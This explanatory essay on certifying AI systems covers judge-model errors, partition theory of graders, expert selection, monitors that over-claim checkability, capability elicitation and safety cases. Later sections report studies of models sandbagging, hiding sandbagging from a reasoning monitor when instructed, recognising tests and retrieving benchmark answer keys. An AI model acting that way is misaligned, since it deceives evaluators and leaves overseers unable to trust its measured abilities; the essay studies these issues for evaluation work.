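A judge that never contradicted itself could still be inaccurate. If it always preferred the longer answer, it would hardly ever contradict itself, but its verdicts would mostly reflect length. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) distinguish a grader's reliability (how stable its results are) from its validity (whether it measures what it is meant to). They argue that researchers have paid much more attention to reliability.

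Researchers usually defend a judge model's validity by showing that its scores correlate with human ones. Chehbouni and colleagues think this defence is weak because the human scores may be poor too. In SummEval, a popular collection of graded summaries, human raters scored "fluency" from 1 to 5 according to whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Later studies gave judge models a different definition of fluency, or none, and some used scales from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100. Even if the models' scores correlate with the human ones, it is unclear what both measure. Agreement also proves little if people and the judge miss the same errors, which is a serious risk when the work is too hard for both.

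Goel and colleagues (2025) found that judge models give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. For example, a judge that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will accept that answer from another model and may reject Canberra. This matters for certification because they also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

Adding more judges therefore may not help much. Feng and colleagues combined the verdicts of three strong models, and contradictions on the harder set fell only from 25.0 percent, the best single model's figure, to 24.5 percent. In a panel of three weaker models they fell from 41.5 to 40.0 percent. (A certifier can also let competing systems criticise each other's answers before the judge decides, which is a different method.)

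### Correcting for the judge's errors

If a certifier knows how often a judge errs, it can correct the total even though it can't correct individual verdicts. Suppose a judge flags 80 percent of bad answers (its true-positive rate, TPR) and also wrongly flags 20 percent of good ones (its false-positive rate, FPR). If the examinee's true failure rate is θ, the judge will flag a share *F* of all answers, where

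*F* = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ)

Solving for the failure rate gives

θ = (*F* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the judge flags 80 percent of bad answers and 20 percent of good ones. If it flags 26 percent of all answers, the estimated failure rate is (0.26 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), or 10 percent. A certifier who took the judge's verdicts at face value would report 26 percent. However, the correction is sensitive to the error rates: if the judge actually flags 25 percent of good answers, the estimate falls to about 1.8 percent.

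Certifiers have to estimate these error rates from answers that people have graded. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of answers graded by both people and the judge, and a much larger set graded only by the judge. The small set is used to calculate a plausible range for each error rate. If the judge flagged eight of the ten answers that people graded as bad, the range for its true-positive rate would be about 60 to 88 percent. The method then looks for the failure rate that best explains both sets of grades while keeping the judge's error rates within their ranges.

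This reduced the mean squared error of the estimates by up to about 9 percent compared with similar methods. A version that allowed the judge's error rates to vary with its confidence reduced it by up to about 30 percent compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when there were few human grades. However, the estimate is biased if a true error rate lies outside its range. A certifier should not reuse error rates measured on a weaker examinee, because a stronger one may make fewer obvious mistakes, and the judge may catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

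Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved a limit on what such corrections can save. If the judge is no more accurate than the examinee, a certifier still needs at least half as many correct labels as it would need without the judge, however many verdicts the judge provides. (Correct labels here are grades known to be right, for example from human experts.)

Suppose an examinee answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a judge with the same accuracy flags every answer it disagrees with. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. At best, the judge catches all 100 of the examinee's errors and makes its own 100 errors on other questions, so half of the 200 answers it flags are correct.

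The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance that the judge's verdicts leave unexplained. Without the judge, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. With the judge, the unflagged answers are all correct, so they have no variance. The flagged fifth, half of which are correct, have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so the average across all answers is 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05. The certifier therefore needs 0.05/0.09, or about 56 percent, of the original number of labels. This percentage falls towards 50 as both systems approach perfect accuracy. If they make some of the same errors, the reduction in labels is smaller.

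The theorem covers cases such as certifying a new leading model with older models as judges. It doesn't apply to a judge that has better information than the examinee, such as a reference answer, because that judge may be more accurate. All of these corrections also need some labels known to be right. For a new medical theory that nobody can assess yet, a certifier can't measure the judge's error rates and so can't correct for them.

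### The distinctions a grader can draw

In all these errors, the grader can't tell the flawed answer from a correct one, so it can't mark the flaw down. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) builds a mathematical theory on this idea. For any system, human or machine, the theory sorts all possible inputs into *cells*, with two inputs in the same cell if the system can't tell them apart. The full set of cells is the system's *partition*. The theory's main assumption is that a system's reply depends only on the input's cell, so the system must reply the same way to any two inputs it can't tell apart.

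A small version of Mahran's example has four inputs, V3, F3, V8 and F8. Each is a worked solution to a problem. The letter shows whether the reasoning is valid (V) or flawed (F), and the number is the final answer. The grader reads only the final answer, so its partition has two cells, {V3, F3} and {V8, F8}.

Mahran's *echo test* measures whether an examinee can make the same distinctions as the grader. The grader sends a solution, and the examinee must send back one that looks the same to the grader. If the grader sends F3, both F3 and V3 are acceptable replies. Here are four possible examinees.

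| Examinee | Its cells | Replies to V3, F3, V8, F8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything but always returns valid reasoning | {V3}, {F3}, {V8}, {F8} | V3, V3, V8, V8 | Passes all four |
| Reads only the final answer | {V3, F3}, {V8, F8} | V3, V3, V8, V8 | Passes all four |
| Reads only the final answer and mistakes 8 for 3 | {V3, F3, V8, F8} | V3, V3, V3, V3 | Fails on V8 and F8 |
| Reads everything but mistakes 8 for 3 | {V3, V8}, {F3, F8} | V3, F3, V3, F3 | Fails on V8 and F8 |

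The first two examinees give identical replies, so the grader can't tell that one of them can read the reasoning. The third is bound to fail because it has to give V3 and V8 the same reply, and no reply has both 3 and 8 as its final answer. The fourth fails for the same reason, although it can see something the grader can't.

Mahran proves that this asymmetry is general. If an examinee can distinguish every pair of inputs that the grader can, each of its cells lies inside one of the grader's cells. It then has enough information to tell which of the grader's cells an input is in and to give a reply suited to that cell. It can therefore draw every distinction needed to pass any test this grader can mark, as long as every input has an acceptable reply. If the examinee confuses even one pair that the grader can distinguish, and the grader tries both inputs, the examinee will fail the echo test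 on at least one of them.

Passing on every input shows that the examinee draws at least the distinctions the grader draws. This sets a lower bound on what the examinee can distinguish but no upper bound, because an examinee that draws many more distinctions could give exactly the same replies as one that draws only the grader's. Better prompting of the examinee won't raise the lower bound, since a pass would look the same either way, but a grader that draws finer distinctions can raise it.

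In the example, the certifier could add a second grader that reads only the reasoning. Together the two graders can distinguish all four inputs. If the first examinee now returns each solution unchanged, it passes and has shown that it can read the reasoning. If it keeps returning valid reasoning, it fails on F3 and F8, exactly as the second examinee does. The graders still can't tell whether the first examinee is unable to read the reasoning or is hiding that it can.

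A second grader that also read only the final answer would have added nothing. In general, a new member makes a panel sharper only if it can distinguish some pair that the other members all confuse. This may be one reason Feng and colleagues' panels did little better than their best members. Combining votes can also help by averaging out random errors, but the theory doesn't cover that effect.

The floor concerns only the ability to tell inputs apart, which Mahran treats as necessary for competence but not sufficient. A photocopier would pass the echo test, and so would a language model that can repeat its prompt word for word but can't solve any of the problems. The floor is therefore rather uninformative for modern language models. The negative result is more useful, because a grader who sees only replies can't rule out that the system makes finer distinctions than the grader does.

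### How far the theory applies

Mahran's basic results assume that an examinee always gives the same reply to the same input. But language models often choose their words partly at random, so a weak examinee can pass by luck. Suppose an examinee can't distinguish V3 from V8 and answers 3 with probability *p* and 8 otherwise. It passes on both inputs with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 1/4. If the grader tries each input five times, the probability of passing every time is at most (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. Randomness therefore makes the floor less certain, but a few repetitions restore most of the certainty. The calculation assumes independent replies, so it doesn't cover an examinee that remembers its earlier ones.

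The assumption that two inputs are either distinguishable or not causes more trouble. A grader may see no difference between essays A and B, or between B and C, and still see that A is better than C. No partition can describe this grader, because A and B would have to share a cell, as would B and C, which would put A and C in the same cell too. Mahran leaves open whether the results extend to such gradual differences, which are common in the open-ended work that is hardest to grade.

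The floor also requires the grader to try every input, or at least both members of every pair that the examinee might confuse. That is easy with four inputs but impossible with 10¹⁵ business letters. Mahran does not calculate how many tests a grader would need to find a confused pair. With random tests, a certifier can use the sampling methods for average-case claims, but a pass no longer shows that the examinee draws every distinction the grader does.

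The theory's limits depend on what counts as the grader. A mathematician given two versions of a 17-million-line proof probably could not tell which one had a faulty step, but could run both through Lean and see which one passes. We can treat the mathematician and Lean together as a single, sharper grader, and the theory's results then apply to the combination. An answer key or a measuring instrument can sharpen a grader in the same way. But Lean would not have helped the Yang–Mills committee choose between two provable statements when only one described the right theory. The committee had to make that choice using distinctions its own members could see.

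## Whether a certifier can know where its own judgement fails

A certifier that cannot grade every answer could still be reliable if it withheld the verdicts it was likely to get wrong. Suppose it gives 1,000 verdicts, of which 700 are right. If it withholds 80 percent of its wrong verdicts and only 10 percent of its right ones, 630 right and 60 wrong verdicts remain, and its accuracy rises from 70 to 91 percent. If it withholds half of each kind because it can't tell them apart, its accuracy stays at 70 percent.

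A grader is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80 percent of the time when it is 80 percent confident. For its confidence to help decide which verdicts to withhold, it must also be higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. The grader in the example would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 70 percent confidence in every verdict, but nobody could use that number to choose which ones to withhold.

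Withholding judgement also narrows what the certificate covers. The answers left unjudged are probably the harder ones, so the 91 percent applies only to the kinds of answers that the grader judged.

### People who misjudge their own ability

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that people who lack a skill often can't tell that they lack it. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and see nothing wrong on rereading the sentence. In one of their studies, 45 Cornell students answered 20 logical reasoning questions. The lowest-scoring quarter averaged the 12th percentile but placed their scores at the 62nd. On average, they thought they had answered 14.2 questions correctly, but they had answered only 9.6 correctly. The highest-scoring quarter averaged the 86th percentile and placed their scores at the 68th.

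In another of the studies, Kruger and Dunning had the lowest and highest quarters of scorers on a grammar test return several weeks later to grade five other students' tests. The highest quarter's grades correlated at 0.66 on average with the true scores, and the lowest quarter's at only 0.37. The weaker students didn't lower their opinion of their own work after seeing better work.

Critics think much of the self-assessment pattern is a statistical artifact. Part of any test score is luck, so the lowest quarter includes some people who scored below their usual level. If they report their usual ability accurately, they seem to overestimate themselves. This is regression to the mean, and researchers can largely avoid it by sorting people on one set of questions and measuring the errors in their self-assessments on another.

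General overconfidence can produce the rest. Suppose nobody has any insight and everyone guesses the 65th percentile. People at the 12th percentile then overestimate themselves by 53 points, while people at the 86th underestimate themselves by only 21. Kruger and Dunning had argued that regression alone would make the errors at the two ends equally large, but a shared optimistic guess explains why they aren't. McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026) describe a real case in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*. 2,043 hospital visitors took a quiz about Covid-19. The lowest-scoring quarter got about 35 percent right and the highest about 55 percent, but people at every level rated their knowledge at about 7 out of 10.

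A reply in The Psychologist defended the original account, noting that the effect shrank but remained when researchers sorted students by their earlier grades. Sorting this way addresses regression to the mean, but it doesn't rule out a shared optimistic guess, which would produce the same pattern however researchers sorted people.

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) measured insight more directly in *Skill and self-knowledge*. They had 151 students and graduates solve 90 visual puzzles and rate their confidence after each one. Weaker performers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But they were also less confident overall, and their lack of insight did not explain why they overestimated their scores.

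*A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths) repeated two of the 1999 studies with about 3,500 people each. A model in which weaker performers are more likely to misjudge whether an answer is right fitted the results better than one in which everyone is equally likely to. Under the better model, the estimated chance of misjudging an answer in the grammar study was 45 percent for someone with no correct answers and 35 percent for someone with a perfect score. *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect* (Gignac, 2024) analysed two samples of similar size and found that the effect added at most 7 to 9 percentile points of overestimation, in about 0.2 percent of participants.

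The evidence therefore suggests that people who know less are worse at telling which of their answers are wrong, but there is little support for the popular idea that the least competent people are the most confident. Withholding verdicts would still work worst for the graders who most need it, because they are the least able to tell where their judgement fails. In the extreme case described by Mahran's partition theory, a grader can't distinguish a flawed answer from a sound one, so it has no reason to withhold its verdict on either.

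### Choosing an expert without being one

A certifier that can't judge an answer itself can try to judge who is likely to be right. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, without relying on the novice's own opinions about the subject. A buyer faces the same problem if two certifiers give opposite verdicts on an AI system.

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

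- the arguments the experts give
- whether other experts agree with them
- appraisals of the experts by people who know the field, including formal qualifications
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

A novice can't check most premises in a technical argument, but may notice that one of two experts answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman regarded this as some evidence of expertise, though he warned that quick, polished answers can mislead. The warning applies strongly to language models, which can write fluently about things they get wrong. Appraisals and qualifications help only if the novice has reason to trust whoever gave them.

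Agreement between experts is weaker evidence when their judgements depend on each other. Suppose an expert accepts 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, and a novice initially gives a claim a 50 percent chance of being true. If the expert accepts the claim, that chance rises to 80 percent. It rises to 94 percent if a second, equally good expert independently accepts the claim, but stays at 80 percent if the second expert only repeats the first. Goldman showed that the second opinion adds support only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. Because models' mistakes tend to become more alike as the models improve, a certifier can't assume that ten judge models provide ten independent opinions.

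An outsider can often find out about interests more easily. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofits, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study their most promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole difference. Still, a reader who knows that a drug company paid for a study has a reason to discount a favourable report.

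For AI certificates, the direction of the bias depends on the claim. A developer gains from a floor claim that is too high when it is selling a model, and from a ceiling claim that is too low when it has to keep its models below an agreed limit. An outside evaluator has a similar conflict of interest if the developer pays for the test or can refuse access to the next model. A buyer can ask about these arrangements without understanding the test.

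The buyer can use the answers to judge how much to trust a certifier, but not whether the certificate is true. The buyer also can't use them to detect a bias that everyone in a field shares. Goldman gives the example of a research community that exaggerates the strength of its evidence to attract funding. If every AI evaluator depended on the same few developers for access, comparing evaluators would not expose any bias this caused.

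Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence of expertise. A novice can check some of an expert's past answers without being an expert, because some questions that only experts can answer today will be easy for anyone to answer later. In 2001, only someone with specialised knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone in the city on that day will be able to see the answer. Someone who is repeatedly right about such questions probably has expertise, especially if the questions had so many possible answers that a lucky guess was unlikely.

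A certifier could build a record by publishing its verdicts before the results are known. It might predict, for example, that a system will resolve at least 90 percent of a company's support requests without human help, and the company could check the figure after three months. After 300 verdicts without a mistake, a buyer could use the rule of three to bound the certifier's error rate on verdicts of that kind at about 1 percent. But the buyer would have to decide which other verdicts are of that kind. A good record on support requests is weak evidence that the certifier is right about medical theories, and judging whether two kinds of question are similar enough may take expertise that the buyer lacks.

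### Models that decide what they can check

An AI system that monitors another system has to decide which rules it can check mechanically. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. If the monitor leaves that decision to a simple program too, the program may clear every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and nobody will look at them again. Rhodes calls this error over-claiming.

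Rhodes had four language models sort 832 items, mostly single conditions from rules, into those a fixed check could settle and those that needed judgement. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but much less on conditions from the EU AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which regulates US brokers. Another 73 conditions came from the rules of a credit agent already in use. The table shows how often each model over-claimed on conditions that needed judgement. It includes a fifth, smaller reasoning model that Rhodes tested later.

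| Model | Regulatory text (78 conditions) | Credit agent's rules (24 conditions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 | 37% | 46% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 41% | 92% |

Every model over-claimed more often on the credit agent's rules than on regulatory text. GPT-4o went from over-claiming least often of the five to second most often, so a certifier could not have picked a safe model from the results on regulatory text. Rhodes thinks the agent's rules misled the models by sounding mechanical. One rule mentions a data field, "customer_consent_logged", which a program can easily read. But the agent fills in that field itself, so the program would only be checking the agent's own account of what it did.

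The rates are very uncertain because only 24 of the 73 conditions needed judgement. GPT-4o over-claimed on 17 of them (95 percent confidence interval 51 to 85 percent) and Opus on 7 (15 to 49 percent). For 20 of the 24, the agent's own rules called for both a fixed check and judgement, so counting those as checkable would leave only four conditions. The upward shift in every model is better evidence than any single percentage, but all the rules came from one agent, and the models are old, so newer ones may behave differently.

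Asking several models helped only when they made different mistakes. On regulatory text, the original four models all called 33 conditions checkable, and 97 percent of those were. On the credit agent's rules, they all called 41 conditions checkable and were wrong about seven. Their unanimous verdicts were therefore 83 percent accurate, compared with 67 percent for calling every condition checkable. This is Goldman's point about agreement, since a unanimous vote can't catch a mistake that all the models share.

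Rhodes also tried using a judge model to test programs written to check a condition. A program passed if its results matched the judge's verdicts. Programs that matched the judge on some cases usually matched it on new ones, but this did not make it more likely that the condition was really checkable, since a program can copy the judge's mistakes as consistently as its correct verdicts.

A stricter method tested the programs themselves instead of relying on the models' opinions. Among other things, a program had to use records the agent could not alter and give the same result after neutral rewording. The method rejected five of the seven mistakes that had passed the unanimous vote. But it accepted only 20 conditions, three of them wrongly, so the monitor would have had to send many more conditions to a judge.

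### Confidence at the edge of ability

Most research on models' self-knowledge tests whether a model's confidence in an answer matches its chance of being right. Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, but those predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

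A model can be well calibrated on average and still be badly overconfident on the hardest questions. Suppose a model reports 90 percent confidence on each of 1,000 questions. It answers 855 of 900 easy questions correctly and 45 of 100 hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 90 percent, which matches its confidence, but it gets more than half of the hard questions wrong. To discover this, a certifier needs correct answers to enough hard questions, and those are the answers it is least likely to have.

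Rhodes points out that a model can also be well calibrated about its answers and still misjudge which questions a fixed check can settle. To test whether the model would at least give inconsistent readings when a condition needed judgement, Rhodes had it read the relevant facts from each record five times. The amount of disagreement separated checkable conditions from the others no better than chance. On one condition, whether the agent had avoided giving advice on debt restructuring, the model made the same judgement every time. The result is weak evidence about confidence in general, because only 20 conditions reached this test and the required output format may itself have made the readings almost identical.

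Rewording gave a more useful warning for some models. When Rhodes put neutral phrases around a condition, GPT-4o changed its classification on 44 percent of the conditions that the models disagreed about, compared with 7 percent of those they agreed on. For Opus the figures were 33 and 5 percent, but Llama and Sonnet showed no clear difference. For models that do show a difference, a certifier could withhold verdicts that change when the wording changes, but this would miss any mistake that a model makes consistently.

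A judge's confidence can still be useful if the certifier checks it against known answers, as Shen and colleagues did when they corrected for judge models' errors. But the certifier can't use human-graded answers to tell whether that confidence is informative on questions beyond the graders' ability.

### Who certifies the certifier

If a company uses one model to certify another, it needs a reason to trust the first. A third model could certify the first, but then the company needs a reason to trust the third. Adding certifiers can also raise the chance of a false pass. If each certifier in a chain of five has a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing the system it examines, the chance of at least one false pass can be as high as 25 percent. A model that certified itself would still have its own blind spots, and a theorem limits self-certification even by formal proof.

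Track records offer a way to stop the regress, because anyone can check an expert's prediction of an eclipse by looking up, without first being certified. Goldman added that once novices have verified a few experts this way, they can reasonably place some trust in people those experts train or recommend. An AI certifier's record is harder to carry over to its next version, because an update can change how it judges. When Rhodes repeated the classifications months later, three unchanged models gave the same answers 97 to 99 percent of the time, but the fourth, which its developer had upgraded in the meantime, was less consistent.

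This solution works best where results arrive quickly, often, and in a form anyone can recognise. Weather forecasts, chess games and many repairs meet these conditions. Medical treatment partly meets them, but a patient who recovers might have done so without the medicine, so a certifier needs to compare treated patients with similar untreated ones.

A certifier that judges ten-year business plans would wait ten years for its first result, and by then it would probably be using different models. A panel that verifies AGI may give only one verdict, which is not enough for a track record. When a certifier attests that a system lacks a dangerous ability, the clearest evidence of a mistake would be the harm the certificate was meant to rule out.

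In other cases the only outcome is somebody's judgement. No later event will show, for example, whether a lender's disclosure to a customer was "adequate". Rhodes draws on the legal distinction between rules, whose content is settled before anyone acts, and standards, which gain content when someone judges what was done. A final court ruling can end the regress for a legal standard because the court has the authority to decide the matter, so a certifier could build a track record by predicting rulings. A ruling can't end the regress for a scientific theory, because no court has the authority to make a theory true.

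## Showing that a system lacks an ability

A model that fails every task in a test of hacking skill may be unable to hack, but the tester may also have used a poor set-up, or the model may have held back. The failure is stronger evidence of inability if a capable model would rarely fail the same test. Suppose a certifier initially gives the model a 50 percent chance of having the ability. If a capable model would fail 30 percent of the time, the failure lowers that chance to 23 percent. If a capable model would fail only 5 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

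If the test set-up caused the failure, repeating the test adds little, because the same set-up will cause it again. So even without the theoretical limit on what a grader can infer from replies, a claim that a model lacks an ability needs evidence that the tester got the model's best performance.

### Bringing out what a system can do

The standard software for ARC-AGI-3 let GPT-6 Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. An adapter that preserved the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations raised its score from 62.7 to 99.9 percent. The two scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* allows a comparison at the same setting.

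| Reasoning effort | Standard software | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. A tester who had tried only the standard software at low effort might have certified that Astra could not solve most games of this kind. The tester could have avoided this mistake without a bigger budget, since the run at maximum effort cost about $26,000 with the standard software and $17,000 with the adapter.

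OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official software and 38.3 percent when its reasoning was retained and its conversations were condensed. The official software had discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages when the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed a larger effect.

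ARC Prize keeps the standard software because it lets every company's model play under the same conditions. That is a good reason when the aim is to rank models, but a claim about the most a model can do has to cover the set-ups that users will have. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out how the testers elicited them is only a claim about a testing configuration.

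A model's score also depends on its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write while working on a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens on 12 FrontierMath problems added 11.7 percentage points on average. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, added 11.9 points. The gains differed widely between models, and a similar increase added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

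The models could also submit more than one answer, which raised the share of tasks solved by 6 to 17 percentage points across the five main benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. This is the right way to count for a claim about hacking, because an attacker can usually see which attempt worked. It would be too generous for medical advice, since a patient who receives five different diagnoses can't tell which is correct.

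McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on 71 hacking puzzles, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. If a model's score was still rising when the test stopped, a certifier can't treat that score as the most the model can achieve. Newer models also usually scored higher at large token budgets, where they solved harder tasks. A budget that was ample for last year's model may therefore be too small to show what this year's model can do.

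Prompting has produced smaller gains. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), the small model GPT-4o mini answered 86 of 100 questions correctly with a plain prompt. A prompt that structured its reasoning raised this to 91, and adding more rules raised it to 93. With only 100 questions, part of the difference may be luck.

Further training can bring out ability with very little data. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained a small model on a single worked example, and its score on a set of reasoning problems rose by 10 points. An example from a programming test had the same effect as one from the reasoning test, so the model probably did not improve by learning how to solve those problems.

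Models also lose points by refusing to answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63 percent, well below the experts' 80 percent. But it declined to answer about 16 of the questions, and counting those refusals as correct raises its score to 90 percent. Whether Astra appears to know less than the experts therefore depends on how the certifier counts refusals. OpenAI counts them as correct because the model may have the knowledge it declines to share, and a user might find a way round the refusal.

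Even the adjusted score isn't an upper bound, since a better set-up might also have corrected some of Astra's wrong answers. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on the model's potential capabilities, and says longer runs, more training and different software might reveal more.

### Models that hold back

All of these methods assume that the model performs as well as it can. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, published a test of whether auditors can catch models that don't. One team prepared five models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged, meaning they scored below their ability on some tests. A second team had to find out which models were sandbagging.

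In the first round, the auditors had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They caught Oak, but they suspected all three harmless models and were confident about releasing only Cedar, which was not harmless.

In the second round, the auditors had another 80 hours and could also train the models. For each test they examined, they trained the suspect model on one correct demonstration of a task, produced by a stronger model. Cedar's scores jumped, and the auditors correctly identified it as holding back. But they became less suspicious of Oak, because they ran out of time to train it on the hacking puzzles, the only test on which it held back. In the end, they classified two of the five models correctly.

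The training worked better than that result suggests. When the researchers later trained Oak on one correct demonstration of a hacking puzzle, its score rose by about 35 points. In every case they tried, a single demonstration from the test on which a model was sandbagging restored its full performance. Demonstrations from other tests did not reliably do so, because they did not correct underperformance confined to one ability.

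The same training also raised the scores of some harmless models, in one case by 10 points on difficult science questions. An auditor who treats every large gain as proof of sandbagging will wrongly flag some harmless models. Oak's gain was also misleading, since the model had been hiding only about 13 points of ability.

Wrongly accusing a model of hiding an ability matters less if the certifier only wants to know how capable the model is. If training on one example raises a model's score by 35 points, anyone who can train the model can do the same. The certifier should therefore not certify the lower score as a ceiling, whether the model was hiding an ability or learned something from the example.

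But the certifier needs correct demonstrations. In the audit, a stronger model supplied them. A certifier testing the most capable model in existence has no stronger model to supply them, and for some tasks no person could write them either.

The audit tested only ten models, five of them from a practice round, and used one team of auditors, which is too little data to estimate error rates. The two sandbagging models in the main round were also built from the same original model. Taylor and colleagues warn that systems that reason about holding back might behave differently. Such systems could be easier to catch, because they may write their plans down, or harder to correct, because they might resist the training.

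OpenAI tested how well Astra can hide deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. It instructed the model to do badly on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. A monitor read the model's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught less than 11 percent of the answers that had become wrong under the instruction. It caught nearly all such answers from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch Astra reliably if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

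Astra did this under instruction, so the experiment is evidence that it can, not that it tends to. When OpenAI only mentioned that it was monitoring the reasoning, Astra did not hide its sandbagging any better than before. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. How reassuring that is depends on how much sandbagging the monitoring would have caught. OpenAI tested a different model with different monitors, but its result shows that a monitor can catch nearly all cases in one model and very few in the next.

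### Recognising a test

A model that holds back only during tests has to recognise them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 413 records of tests and 333 of real use that covered chats and longer tasks such as programming. Each model answered up to five questions about every record, for example whether someone wanted the output for a practical purpose or to assess the model. The record's score was the share of the model's answers that pointed to a test.

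If we pick one test and one real conversation at random, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the test higher about 89 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The two weakest models do so about 76 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best.

These figures depend partly on which conversations the researchers used. All the judging models tended to rate conversations with Claude models as more like real use than those with GPT or Gemini models. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble the traffic a company sees. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted, and it could also recognise a test but deny it.

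Some models' reasoning includes unprompted remarks that they might be in a test. Apollo Research, an outside tester of OpenAI's models, ran Astra through six simulations designed to reveal deception or sabotage. According to OpenAI, Astra's reasoning included such remarks in 41.1 percent of samples at the second-highest reasoning effort, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. At the highest effort, the figure for Astra was 50.6 percent. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

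Experiments that vary whether a model recognises a test give the best evidence on whether that recognition changes the results. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo in which researchers saw more covert misbehaviour when they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and less when they added reasoning about being tested. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is evidence that it affects the model's behaviour.

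Suspecting a test does not always change a model's behaviour much. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with simulated tools, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 53 percent less often for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also mentioned the possibility of a test more often, in 9.6 percent of tasks compared with 2.8 percent, so it might have behaved better because it suspected one. But when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57 percent. Astra could still have recognised some tests without saying so, which might have affected the result. Anthropic likewise found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions much more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour.

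All of these experiments measured how models behave, whereas a ceiling claim is about what they can do. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will not necessarily do worse at mathematics or hacking. Recognising a test can even raise its score. *The Evaluation Differential* mentions models that recognise a benchmark and then retrieve its answer key. For a ceiling claim, overstating a model's ability is a safer error than understating it. The evidence so far shows that leading models can often recognise tests and could hide underperformance if instructed to, but it does not show that they commonly use this recognition to lower their scores.

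### The inability argument

Developers can use a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) uses the term *inability argument* for an argument that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without restrictions on its use. Such an argument depends on a *red team*, experts who look for ways to misuse the system, and on *proxy tasks*, safe substitutes for the dangerous activity. It has six premises, and testing supports some much better than others.

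| Premise | Can testing support it? |
|---|---|
| The red team has identified strategies that could cause the harm. | Hardly. The list comes from the experts' knowledge. |
| A system that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out these strategies. | Partly. Testing can turn up counterexamples. |
| The system fails the proxy tasks even after training on them. | Yes, directly. |
| The training reliably brings out the ability if the system has it. | Partly, through trials on models known to have the ability. |
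| The system will still lack the ability after any learning or modification during its use. | Only for changes that testers have tried. |
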